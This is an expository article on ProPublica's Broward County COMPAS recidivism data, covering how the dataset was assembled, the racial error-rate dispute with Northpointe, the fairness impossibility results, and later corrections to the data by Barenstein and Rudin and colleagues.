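# ProPublica's Broward County COMPAS data and their use as a fairness benchmark

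## How ProPublica built the data and what it found

The Broward County COMPAS data are records on more than 11,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, assembled them to test whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score that the county's judges received at pretrial release hearings, was biased against Black defendants. They published their findings in May 2016 and put the data online. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether automated predictions treat groups of people unequally, soon adopted the data as a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing methods. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) described them as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

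### COMPAS and the Broward jail

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its maker, Northpointe, in 1989. According to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that reported ProPublica's findings, Brennan and Wells sold the company in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate. Northpointe is now called Equivant, and COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) examined four years of scores from a jail in New Mexico.

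Defendants answer some of the 137 questions COMPAS uses, and the rest are filled in from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. Race is not included, but Brennan told ProPublica that a score is less accurate if it leaves out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. To calculate a raw score, the software groups the answers into subscales, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse, multiplies each subscale by a weight, and adds the results to terms for the defendant's age and age at first arrest. Northpointe publishes what goes into the score but not the weights.

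The COMPAS score that a judge sees is a rank from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company sorted the raw scores of a norm group, a reference population of offenders, and divided them into ten equal groups. A defendant with a 4 looks riskier than about 30% of the norm group and less risky than about 60%. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are not probabilities, so a defendant who scores 8 against a norm group of mostly low-risk people could still have a fairly low chance of reoffending. Northpointe built the general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

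In 2008, the Broward County sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS to relieve crowding in its jails, which a court-appointed monitor had overseen since 1994. Rather than build another jail, the office hoped to identify defendants who were safe enough to release before trial. From then on, staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing murder and other capital charges, who could not get pretrial release anyway. The county gave the scores to the judges who decided on release but did not use them in sentencing.

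The sheriff's office also commissioned a validation study, which was carried out at Florida State University. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) examined a year of Broward scores and found predictive accuracy "equivalent" across races. But as Angwin and colleagues point out, it did not examine whether the tool sorted defendants of different races differently into low and high risk. Brennan's own 2009 validation study did not examine this either. A tool can be equally accurate overall for two groups and still tend to rate risk too high in one and too low in the other. ProPublica set out to look for this pattern.

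### From a records request to a data file

ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodology ProPublica published with the article, describes the steps that followed. In response to a public-records request, the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

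Because the scores did not show what people went on to do, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, the same technique the Florida State team had used. They used jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state's Department of Corrections to work out when each person was free, and they relied on the sheriff's classification of race. Misspelt names and wrong birth dates produced some false matches. When the reporters checked a random 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%, give or take 1.8 points, which would be roughly 440 people across the whole set.

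ProPublica's reporters then had to match each score to the arrest that led to it, which the sheriff's records did not always make clear. They accepted a case if its arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment, and dropped people if they could find no such case.

The outcome in the data is re-arrest within two years. ProPublica adapted its definition from Northpointe's 2009 study, counting criminal offences that resulted in a jail booking and took place after the offence for which the person was scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for older crimes. It included misdemeanours, such as driving with an expired licence. For violent re-arrest, it used the FBI's category of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Re-arrest is a proxy for reoffending, which the data do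 not measure directly. The data omit crimes that never led to an arrest and crimes that led to an arrest outside the records ProPublica searched.

ProPublica's file of all pretrial defendants has 11,757 people, which it trimmed to 10,331 for later steps. The two-year file, which it used for the error tables, has 7,214. This file includes defendants who either were re-arrested within two years or had at least two years of freedom on record. Barenstein later found that this rule let in too many people with a re-arrest. Further filters, mostly for cases where the charge and the score were too far apart in time, reduce the number to 6,172. ProPublica used this smaller set for a regression of scores on race and other factors. It contains 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a re-run of the analysis with a fairness software library. There are only 509 Hispanic,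 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, which helps explain why almost every comparison drawn from these data is between Black and white defendants.

ProPublica released a database, spreadsheet files and its notebook of calculations as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. The data include each defendant's COMPAS scores, age, sex, race, criminal history, time in custody and later arrests.

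The release does not include defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to rebuild the score from the release and probation records from the clerk's office, and counted how many of the inputs they could recover. They had all 4 items for criminal involvement and 8 of 9 for history of violence, but none of the 12 for vocational and educational problems and none of the 10 for substance abuse. Without the missing items, nobody outside the company can recompute a Broward defendant's score.

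Northpointe did not build COMPAS from the Broward data, and the tool was already finished when the Broward defendants were scored. The company first developed it in 1998 and drew its norm group from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails, parole and probation offices around the United States. A model that researchers train on the Broward files is different from COMPAS and has fewer inputs.

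### The error tables

ProPublica's central calculation sorts people into four groups by score and outcome. ProPublica borrowed it from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had tested a rival tool on 532 men in a work-release programme. The reporters counted any score of 5 to 10 as "higher risk", citing Northpointe's guide, which says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

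The version of *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) that was online the day after publication misstated the score ranges for the labels, giving "low" as 1 to 3 and "medium" as 4 to 7. The current page gives them as 1 to 4 and 5 to 7, which matches the guide. The error was only in the text. In Responsibly's re-run, the 3,421 people with the label "low" are exactly those with scores of 1 to 4, and the error tables are identical in both versions of the page.

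These are the counts for the two groups:

| Group and outcome | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no re-arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, re-arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no re-arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, re-arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Every rate in the dispute over COMPAS is one of these numbers divided by a total.

| Rate | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
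|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the whole group with a re-arrest | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | Among people with no re-arrest, the share with a higher-risk score | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | Among people with a re-arrest, the share with a low score | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people with a higher-risk score, the share with a re-arrest | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

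ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Both errors disadvantage Black defendants, because the first overstates their risk and the second understates the risk of white defendants.

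The error rate depends on the denominator. The 805 Black defendants who had a higher-risk score and no re-arrest were 45% of all Black defendants with no re-arrest, but 37% of all Black defendants with a higher-risk score. Among white defendants with a higher-risk score, 41% had no re-arrest. By this second measure, the higher-risk label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. Northpointe defended its tool with comparisons of this sort.

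ProPublica also wrote that the score was right 61% of the time, "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". That figure is the positive predictive value for all 7,214 people, and the comparison is a little unfair. With a recidivism rate of 45%, labels assigned by coin flip would have had a positive predictive value of 45%. Counting correct low scores as well, the score classified 65% of defendants correctly. Labeling everyone low risk would have been correct for 55%.

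To test whether the racial gap came from grouping medium scores with high ones, ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high. Both false positive rates fell, but the rate for Black defendants (16%) was still higher than the rate for white defendants (5%). The ratio between the groups grew from about two to about three, while the difference shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. The stricter cutoff also adds everyone who scored 5 to 7 and was then arrested to the false negatives.

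COMPAS produces a separate score for violent crime, which Angwin and colleagues criticized more harshly, calling it "remarkably unreliable". Of the 1,986 people with a medium or high violence score, 389 (20%) had a violent re-arrest. But violent re-arrest was rare in this sample, at 11% overall, and positive predictive value tends to be low when the outcome is rare. The score did separate people to some degree, since 8% of those with low scores had a violent re-arrest. The racial pattern was much as before, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38% and 63%. The 63% figure is based on only 206 white defendants with a violent re-arrest.

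Unlike the rates above, concordance doesn't depend on the choice of a cutoff score. It is the share of pairs of defendants in which the one with the higher score is the one who goes on to a new arrest, and guessing would get 50%. In a sample of 10,314 people, ProPublica found a concordance of 63.6% using the three labels and 66.4% using the full scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study, which described 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. In ProPublica's data, concordance was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%), which agrees with what the Florida State team had found.

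A gap between the sexes has received much less attention. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of women were re-arrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The gap may exist because COMPAS by default ranks women against a norm group of women. Northpointe also offered a test designed for women, but Broward did not use it.

### What judges did with the scores

This kind of audit compares a score with the public record of what happened afterward. It needs no access to the software, so it is about the only kind of audit an outsider can run on a proprietary tool. It can show how often the label and the outcome disagreed, and for whom. The Broward sample is large enough for this purpose because the 21-point gap in false positive rates has a sampling error of about 3 points either way. The audit is much weaker at explaining why the gap arose, because most of the inputs to the score are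 missing.

ProPublica's files record when people entered and left jail, but not what a judge read or why the judge set a particular bond. Higher scores were weakly correlated with longer jail stays (0.21 in Responsibly's re-run). Angwin and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since people with higher scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bond.

John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's release hearings, told ProPublica that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job, but that he had not relied on them for a couple of years. He looked instead at factors such as prior record, the type of crime and ties to the community. COMPAS measures some of the same things, so scores and jail time would have been somewhat correlated even if he had never looked at a score. The article describes two teenagers who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, one with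 a high score and the other with a medium one. Hurley raised their bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and could not recall whether the scores had influenced his decision.

A judge at a release hearing mainly needs to know whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial. ProPublica tested the general and violent scores over two years. This was fair to Northpointe, whose guide uses a two-year outcome for the general scale, but it does not quite match what the judge needs to know. Northpointe had developed a separate pretrial scale, using data on felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, to predict missed court dates and new felony arrests before trial. Broward's defendants also received a failure-to-appear score, but ProPublica left it out of its analysis. A false positive in ProPublica's tables is a person who scored 5 or more and had no recorded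 new arrest in two years, whether that person was released the same day or spent months in jail awaiting trial.

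## Why the same numbers supported opposite verdicts

Northpointe replied in July 2016, two months after the article. Its researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, used ProPublica's own data and argued that the reporters had divided by the wrong totals. ProPublica's false positive rate is a share of the people who had no new arrest, but an official at a release hearing can't yet tell who those people will be. She does know each defendant's score, so she can ask how many people with that label go on to a new arrest. Counted Northpointe's way, the higher-risk label was wrong about equally often for both races (37% for Black and 41% for white defendants). Researchers call equality on this measure predictive parity.

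Northpointe also compared how well the scores ranked defendants within each race, using the AUC (area under the curve). Like the concordance ProPublica calculated, the AUC is the share of pairs of defendants that the score puts in the right order. It was 0.69 for both races. This is a weaker defence than it looks, because each AUC compares defendants only with others of the same race. If the software had added two points to every Black defendant's score, the ranking among Black defendants would not have changed, so their AUC would still have been 0.69.

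In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists with no stake in COMPAS, published a better test in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used calibration, a standard psychologists apply to educational tests, under which a given score should go with the same outcome rate in each group. This test would detect those two added points. Their sample had 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among those labeled "low", 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants were re-arrested. The rates were 53% and 56% for "medium", and 73% and 75% for "high". In a regression that already included age, sex and the COMPAS score, adding race made no significant difference to the prediction, and neither did letting the effect of the score vary by race.

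Flores and colleagues were right that a higher average score for one group does not prove bias. They also objected that the recidivism scales were meant for people on probation or parole, and wrote that using them on pretrial defendants was enough by itself to discredit the study. But Broward County used the scales on pretrial defendants, and ProPublica was auditing that use. Flores and colleagues objected, too, to combining three risk bands into two. Yet when they made the same split, they reproduced the gap they were trying to rebut, with false positive rates of 22% for white defendants and 42% for Black defendants. When they counted only "high" scores as positive, the rates were 5% and 14%.

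### The burden on people with no new arrest

For defendants who would not reoffend, the relevant comparison is how often people like them were labeled higher risk. In this group, Black defendants received that label nearly twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica based its case on this disparity, which remains a concern even though officials cannot identify these defendants in advance.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out what the gap would mean under a very simple rule, in which everyone above the cutoff gets a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. Among people with no re-arrest, the difference in average penalty between the two groups is then

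(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

Suppose a higher-risk label meant 100 extra days in jail. With Broward's false positive rates of 45% and 23%, Black defendants who were not re-arrested would spend about 21 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who were not re-arrested. This example illustrates how unequal error rates can lead to unequal treatment. It does not estimate what happened, because no Broward judge is known to have followed such a rule. It also assumes that the label does harm. Some agencies use high scores to decide who gets extra help, and there a false positive may be a benefit.

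### One identity behind both findings

Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by an identity that holds for any yes-or-no label. In this identity, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN have a re-arrest, and the label correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no re-arrest gives

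FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For a base rate p, the false positive rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). The Broward base rates were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, which makes the first factor 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% in both groups, about what it had across all defendants, the other two factors would multiply to about 0.40. The false positive rates would then be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, even though the tool would satisfy Northpointe's criterion exactly and miss the same share of re-arrests in each group. That gap is about 17 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

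If both groups had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%, the difference in error rates that ProPublica objected to would disappear. But by the same identity, a higher-risk label would then mean a 68% chance of re-arrest for a Black defendant and 56% for a white one. An official who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently by race, which Northpointe's criterion is supposed to prevent.

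Both base rates are somewhat too high because of the mistake Barenstein found in how people were selected for the two-year file, but the argument holds as long as the rates differ. It does not explain why they differ. Because they are rates of arrest, they would reflect any difference in policing as well as any difference in behaviour.

### The impossibility theorem

The identity concerns a label with a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

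- Calibration within groups, in the strong form: of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, 60% have a re-arrest, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people with no re-arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a re-arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two base rates are equal.

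The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with no re-arrest and y the average score of people with one. The average over a whole group is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes the total of the scores equal to the number of re-arrests, so the average must also be p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction, because everyone who will be arrested again gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups and other solutions become possible, such as giving everybody a score of p, but balance isn't guaranteed.

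COMPAS scores are ranks, so applying the theorem requires first replacing each score with the corresponding re-arrest rate. The theorem covers a judge's hunches as well as software, and it still holds if the tool uses race. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. They stated this version without quantifying "nearly". They did not recommend how to choose between the conditions.

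### What equal error rates would cost

A county could still prioritize equal false positive rates. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) examined what the county would give up by doing so. They assumed that each detention has a fixed cost c, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a defendant is then worthwhile whenever the defendant's chance of committing a violent crime is above c, so the same threshold applies to everyone. They proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates also uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each race.

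They tried this on 3,377 Broward defendants, with violent re-arrest within two years as the outcome. They trained their own model on the released data, without race, and used it instead of COMPAS. It ranked defendants slightly better than the COMPAS violence score did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73), and adding race did not improve it. They required each rule to detain 30% of defendants, roughly the share with a COMPAS violence score of 5 or more.

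With a single threshold, the rule detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no violent re-arrest, it detained 32% and 14%. Removing one or another of these disparities, while still detaining 30% overall, had the following estimated costs:

| Requirement | Detainees a single threshold would have released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for each race | 17% | 9% |
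| Same false positive rate for each race | 14% | 7% |
| Same detention rate for each race among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so 7% means 107 violent re-arrests where there would have been 100. They rest on strong assumptions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight, and left out longer-term effects, such as how jail affects someone's job prospects. They also counted violent arrests over two years, although pretrial detention ends with the trial, so they treated detention as preventing crimes that many detainees would have been free to commit. Given the setup, the direction of the result is secure, because a rule with an extra constraint can't beat the best rule without it. The sizes of the increases are much less certain and could easily differ in another county.

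### Do unequal error rates make a tool unfair?

The theorems prove that the criteria conflict, but not that fairness requires all of them. If it doesn't, there may be no dilemma. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike doesn't settle which criteria fairness requires, because each side in the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it, as Deborah Hellman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Defendants may be alike in how risky they look beforehand or in what they go on to do.

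Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a coin example to argue that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The predictor predicts heads for any coin labelled above 0.5. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, half of each room gets heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden considers the predictor perfectly fair despite these differences, because it uses only the labels, not the rooms, and no predictor could have done better.

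This is a good argument, but it doesn't quite vindicate Northpointe. The positive predictive values in the two rooms are 75% and 60%, so predictive parity fails too. The argument rules out all of the eleven criteria Hedden considers except calibration, which is what Flores and colleagues tested.

An obvious objection to Hedden's case is that defendants are not coins. *People Are Not Coins* (Viganò and colleagues, 2022) takes up this objection. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a co-author accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that Hedden's case does not carry over to most systems in use and that some of these may still require equal error rates. A COMPAS score is inferred from how other people with similar answers behaved, whereas a coin's label is a fact about that coin, and the choice of questions affects who bears the mistakes. Hedden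 accepts much of this, including that race, unlike a room assignment, influences what features people have, and that unequal error rates may be evidence of a problem even if they are not wrong in themselves. His argument is also about predictions, and he allows that a decision based on a fair prediction can be unfair.

Defenders of calibration usually argue that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever gets it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. In Broward, a high COMPAS score meant much the same for Black and white defendants but not for men and women, so calibration by race does not establish what a high score means for a Black woman. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group made up of the people an imperfect predictor got wrong.

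A biased official can also produce calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one who wants to release every white defendant and detain some Black ones, where 20% of each group reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into 10%, 20% and 40% risks, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. Every score is accurate on average, yet with a threshold of 30% he detains only Black defendants. The calibration result for COMPAS therefore rules out one kind of bias but not this one, and ProPublica's release lacks the questionnaire answers that would help to check for it.

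Others doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not take a lack of calibration to entail unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Babic and Johnson King, as Hellman describes their view, treat the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether the people using a tool care equally about both groups. At ProPublica's cutoff, the ratio was about three to two among Black defendants and about three to four among white defendants. On Babic and Johnson King's view, this difference is prima facie evidence of unfairness, though a gap in base rates can also produce it.

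### Looking beyond the hearing

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) accepts the mathematics but thinks the argument over criteria is too narrow. He argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because everyone focuses on the moment of decision and treats the rest of society as fixed. A perfect predictor, he points out, would satisfy every condition in the theorem and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because more of them would be arrested again. He attributes that difference to past and present discrimination, so in his view even acting on perfectly accurate predictions would punish people for conditions imposed on them.

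Green suggests that governments could reduce the inequalities that produce different base rates. They could also make a high risk score matter less, for instance by relying less on pretrial detention. Under Chouldechova's penalty formula, halving the difference between the maximum and minimum penalty also halves the extra burden on Black defendants who are not re-arrested, without changing the scores. These remedies seem right as advice to a legislature, but they are less useful to a judge, who still has to choose a cutoff for current cases.

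### Partial satisfaction and the unfairness budget

Another way to soften the result is to stop requiring exact equality. Bell and colleagues (2023) found that tolerating small violations can allow several criteria to be approximately satisfied together, especially with more accurate models. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed that a score can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions made from it have equal error rates, if the two requirements apply at different stages. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion than calibration, called Spanning. Unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

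How much unfairness has to remain? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between groups with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcome between groups with the same score. For Broward, the difference in group share is the Black share of people who were re-arrested minus the Black share of people who were not. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case.

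For ProPublica's own table, the version for yes-or-no labels gives a total of about 0.026 for error-rate imbalance and miscalibration combined. This follows from the two-way label's mean squared error of 0.226 and from Black defendants making up 66% of the people who were re-arrested and 55% of those who were not. Imbalance, which was ProPublica's complaint, accounts for about 56% of the total and miscalibration for 44%. The miscalibration favours Black defendants, who were re-arrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label. Part of this difference comes from merging ten scores into two labels, since white defendants cluster near the bottom of the low band. If Northpointe had exactly equalised the two groups' re-arrest rates within each label, with no gain in accuracy, the error-rate imbalance would have grown by nearly four fifths.

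Elzayn and Goldin also trained their own models on the COMPAS data. As they gave four kinds of model more features, error and total unfairness fell together, close to the predicted line. They then tried standard fairness methods from the software libraries Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and also to raise total unfairness by making the predictions less accurate. When they penalised a model for imbalance among people with a re-arrest, that imbalance shrank, but miscalibration and total unfairness grew.

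They take this to show that accuracy and fairness are complements, which is true of the total but not of each part. A county that cares only about false positives may still have to give up some accuracy to equalize them between groups. The budget is also a net figure. Unfairness to one group at one score can cancel unfairness to the other group at another score, so a small total can hide both.

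## Errors and gaps found in the records

Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and most later theorists took ProPublica's counts as given. In 2019 Barenstein, an economist, plotted how many people in the two-year file were screened with COMPAS in each week of 2013 and 2014. The file should have contained no screenings after 1 April 2014, but they continued to the end of the year.

### 998 people too many

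ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. To be included in the two-year file, a person needed either a re-arrest or two years of freedom. People screened after 1 April 2014 were therefore included only if they were re-arrested. The file contains 998 of them.

Barenstein removed the people whose records covered less than two years after their COMPAS screening. That left 6,216 people, 2,253 of whom had a re-arrest, and lowered the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. He checked this with a survival analysis, which can include people with short follow-up because it counts each person only for as long as the records cover them. By that method, 34% of people in the full data had a re-arrest within two years, compared with 46% in ProPublica's two-year file and 37% in the corrected one.

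| Rate | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The correction does not change ProPublica's main finding. False positive rates stay the same because they are calculated only from people who were not re-arrested, and the correction removes none of them. False negative rates barely change because the 998 re-arrested people it removes had scores similar to those of the other re-arrested people: 62% had a higher-risk score, compared with 63% of the others.

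Correcting the records has a larger effect on claims about what a given score means. ProPublica reported that a higher-risk label was right 61% of the time, but the corrected figure is 52%. Northpointe's figures for how often the label was wrong rise from 37% to 45% for Black defendants and from 41% to 51% for white defendants, which widens the gap between the groups from 4 to 6 percentage points. The re-arrest rates that Flores and colleagues gave for each risk band are also too high.

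Correcting the file barely changes COMPAS's overall accuracy at ProPublica's cutoff, which rises from 65% to 66%. But labelling everyone low risk would be correct for 64% of defendants in the corrected file, up from 55% in the original, so COMPAS's advantage over that rule falls from 10 percentage points to about 2.

The impossibility results still hold. The odds of re-arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants in the original file, and 1.73 times as high in the corrected file. Chouldechova's identity implies that this larger gap slightly increases the conflict between the two sides' criteria.

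### False matches and odd records

ProPublica checked its record matching and found an error rate of 3.75%, give or take 1.8 points. At that rate, the two-year file would contain about 140 to 400 wrongly matched people. A wrong match can add a stranger's arrest to a defendant's record or leave out one of the defendant's own. The check found 15 wrong matches, too few to tell whether they happened more often for one race than for the other.

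Barenstein listed several smaller defects. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people by ID number from the two-year file, for no reason he could find. It calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the screening date, which overstates everyone's age by at least a year. He also could not tell what happened to people who left Florida or died. If they had no new arrest in the Florida records, they would look like people who did not reoffend.

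Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal histories and low scores, and listed 19 examples. One man had 28 prior charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible violence score. According to Northpointe's documentation, only the age terms can lower a score, so Rudin and colleagues concluded that such cases should be impossible unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. Some of the long records could also have been matched to the wrong person. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies to a given case without the questionnaires.

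### The regression and the age curve

ProPublica's error tables do not adjust for differences in age or criminal record between Black and white defendants. To adjust for these, the reporters ran a logistic regression that estimated the chance of a higher-risk score from race, age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later re-arrested. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

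The 45% comes from a coefficient of 0.477. Coefficients in a logistic regression are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so being Black multiplied the odds of a higher-risk score by e^0.477, or about 1.61. Turning odds into a probability requires a starting point, and ProPublica's was a white defendant with about an 18% chance of a higher-risk score:

- The odds for that defendant are 0.18/0.82 = 0.22.
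- Multiplying by 1.61 gives odds of 0.35 for a comparable Black defendant.
- Odds of 0.35 are a probability of 0.35/1.35 = 26%.
- 26% is about 1.45 times 18%.

The same coefficient gives a different percentage when the white defendant's chance is different. If that chance is 50%, the Black counterpart's is 62%, which is only 23% higher. The published figure is therefore not an average over all defendants.

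The race coefficient reflects a difference between Black and white defendants that raises COMPAS scores and that the regression did not fully capture. The software can't add points for being Black, because race is not an input. Rudin and colleagues argued that age could account for much of this difference. Black defendants were younger, with a median age at screening of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

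"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" examines how COMPAS uses age by finding the lowest raw score at each age. A person with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the raw score is a simple weighted sum, as Northpointe's documentation says, these lowest scores should fall on a straight line, but they fall on a curve. For the general score, each extra year lowers the minimum by 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

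ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin and colleagues faulted it for assuming a straight-line effect of age, which isn't quite accurate, but their objection still holds. The regression treats defendants aged 27 and 33 as equally old, although the reconstructed curve changes by about a third of a point between those ages.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 points for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for their best model. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

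These small improvements are weaker evidence than they look. Typical error mostly reflects differences between individuals, so a sizeable difference between groups may barely change it. An average gap of about 0.2 points between Black defendants and everyone else could produce the linear model's improvement, and for a young defendant, a difference of three or four years in age changes the score by that much. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation. That leaves a large role for unpublished questionnaire answers, some closely tied to poverty, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The reconstruction shows that ProPublica's 45% is unreliable, but it does not show that the true figure is near zero.

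Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age, predicting a re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. In their abstract they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but the gaps in their results are smaller. The rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Both gaps are about 20 points for COMPAS, so the age rule reproduces roughly half of the disparity without using race, income or criminal record.

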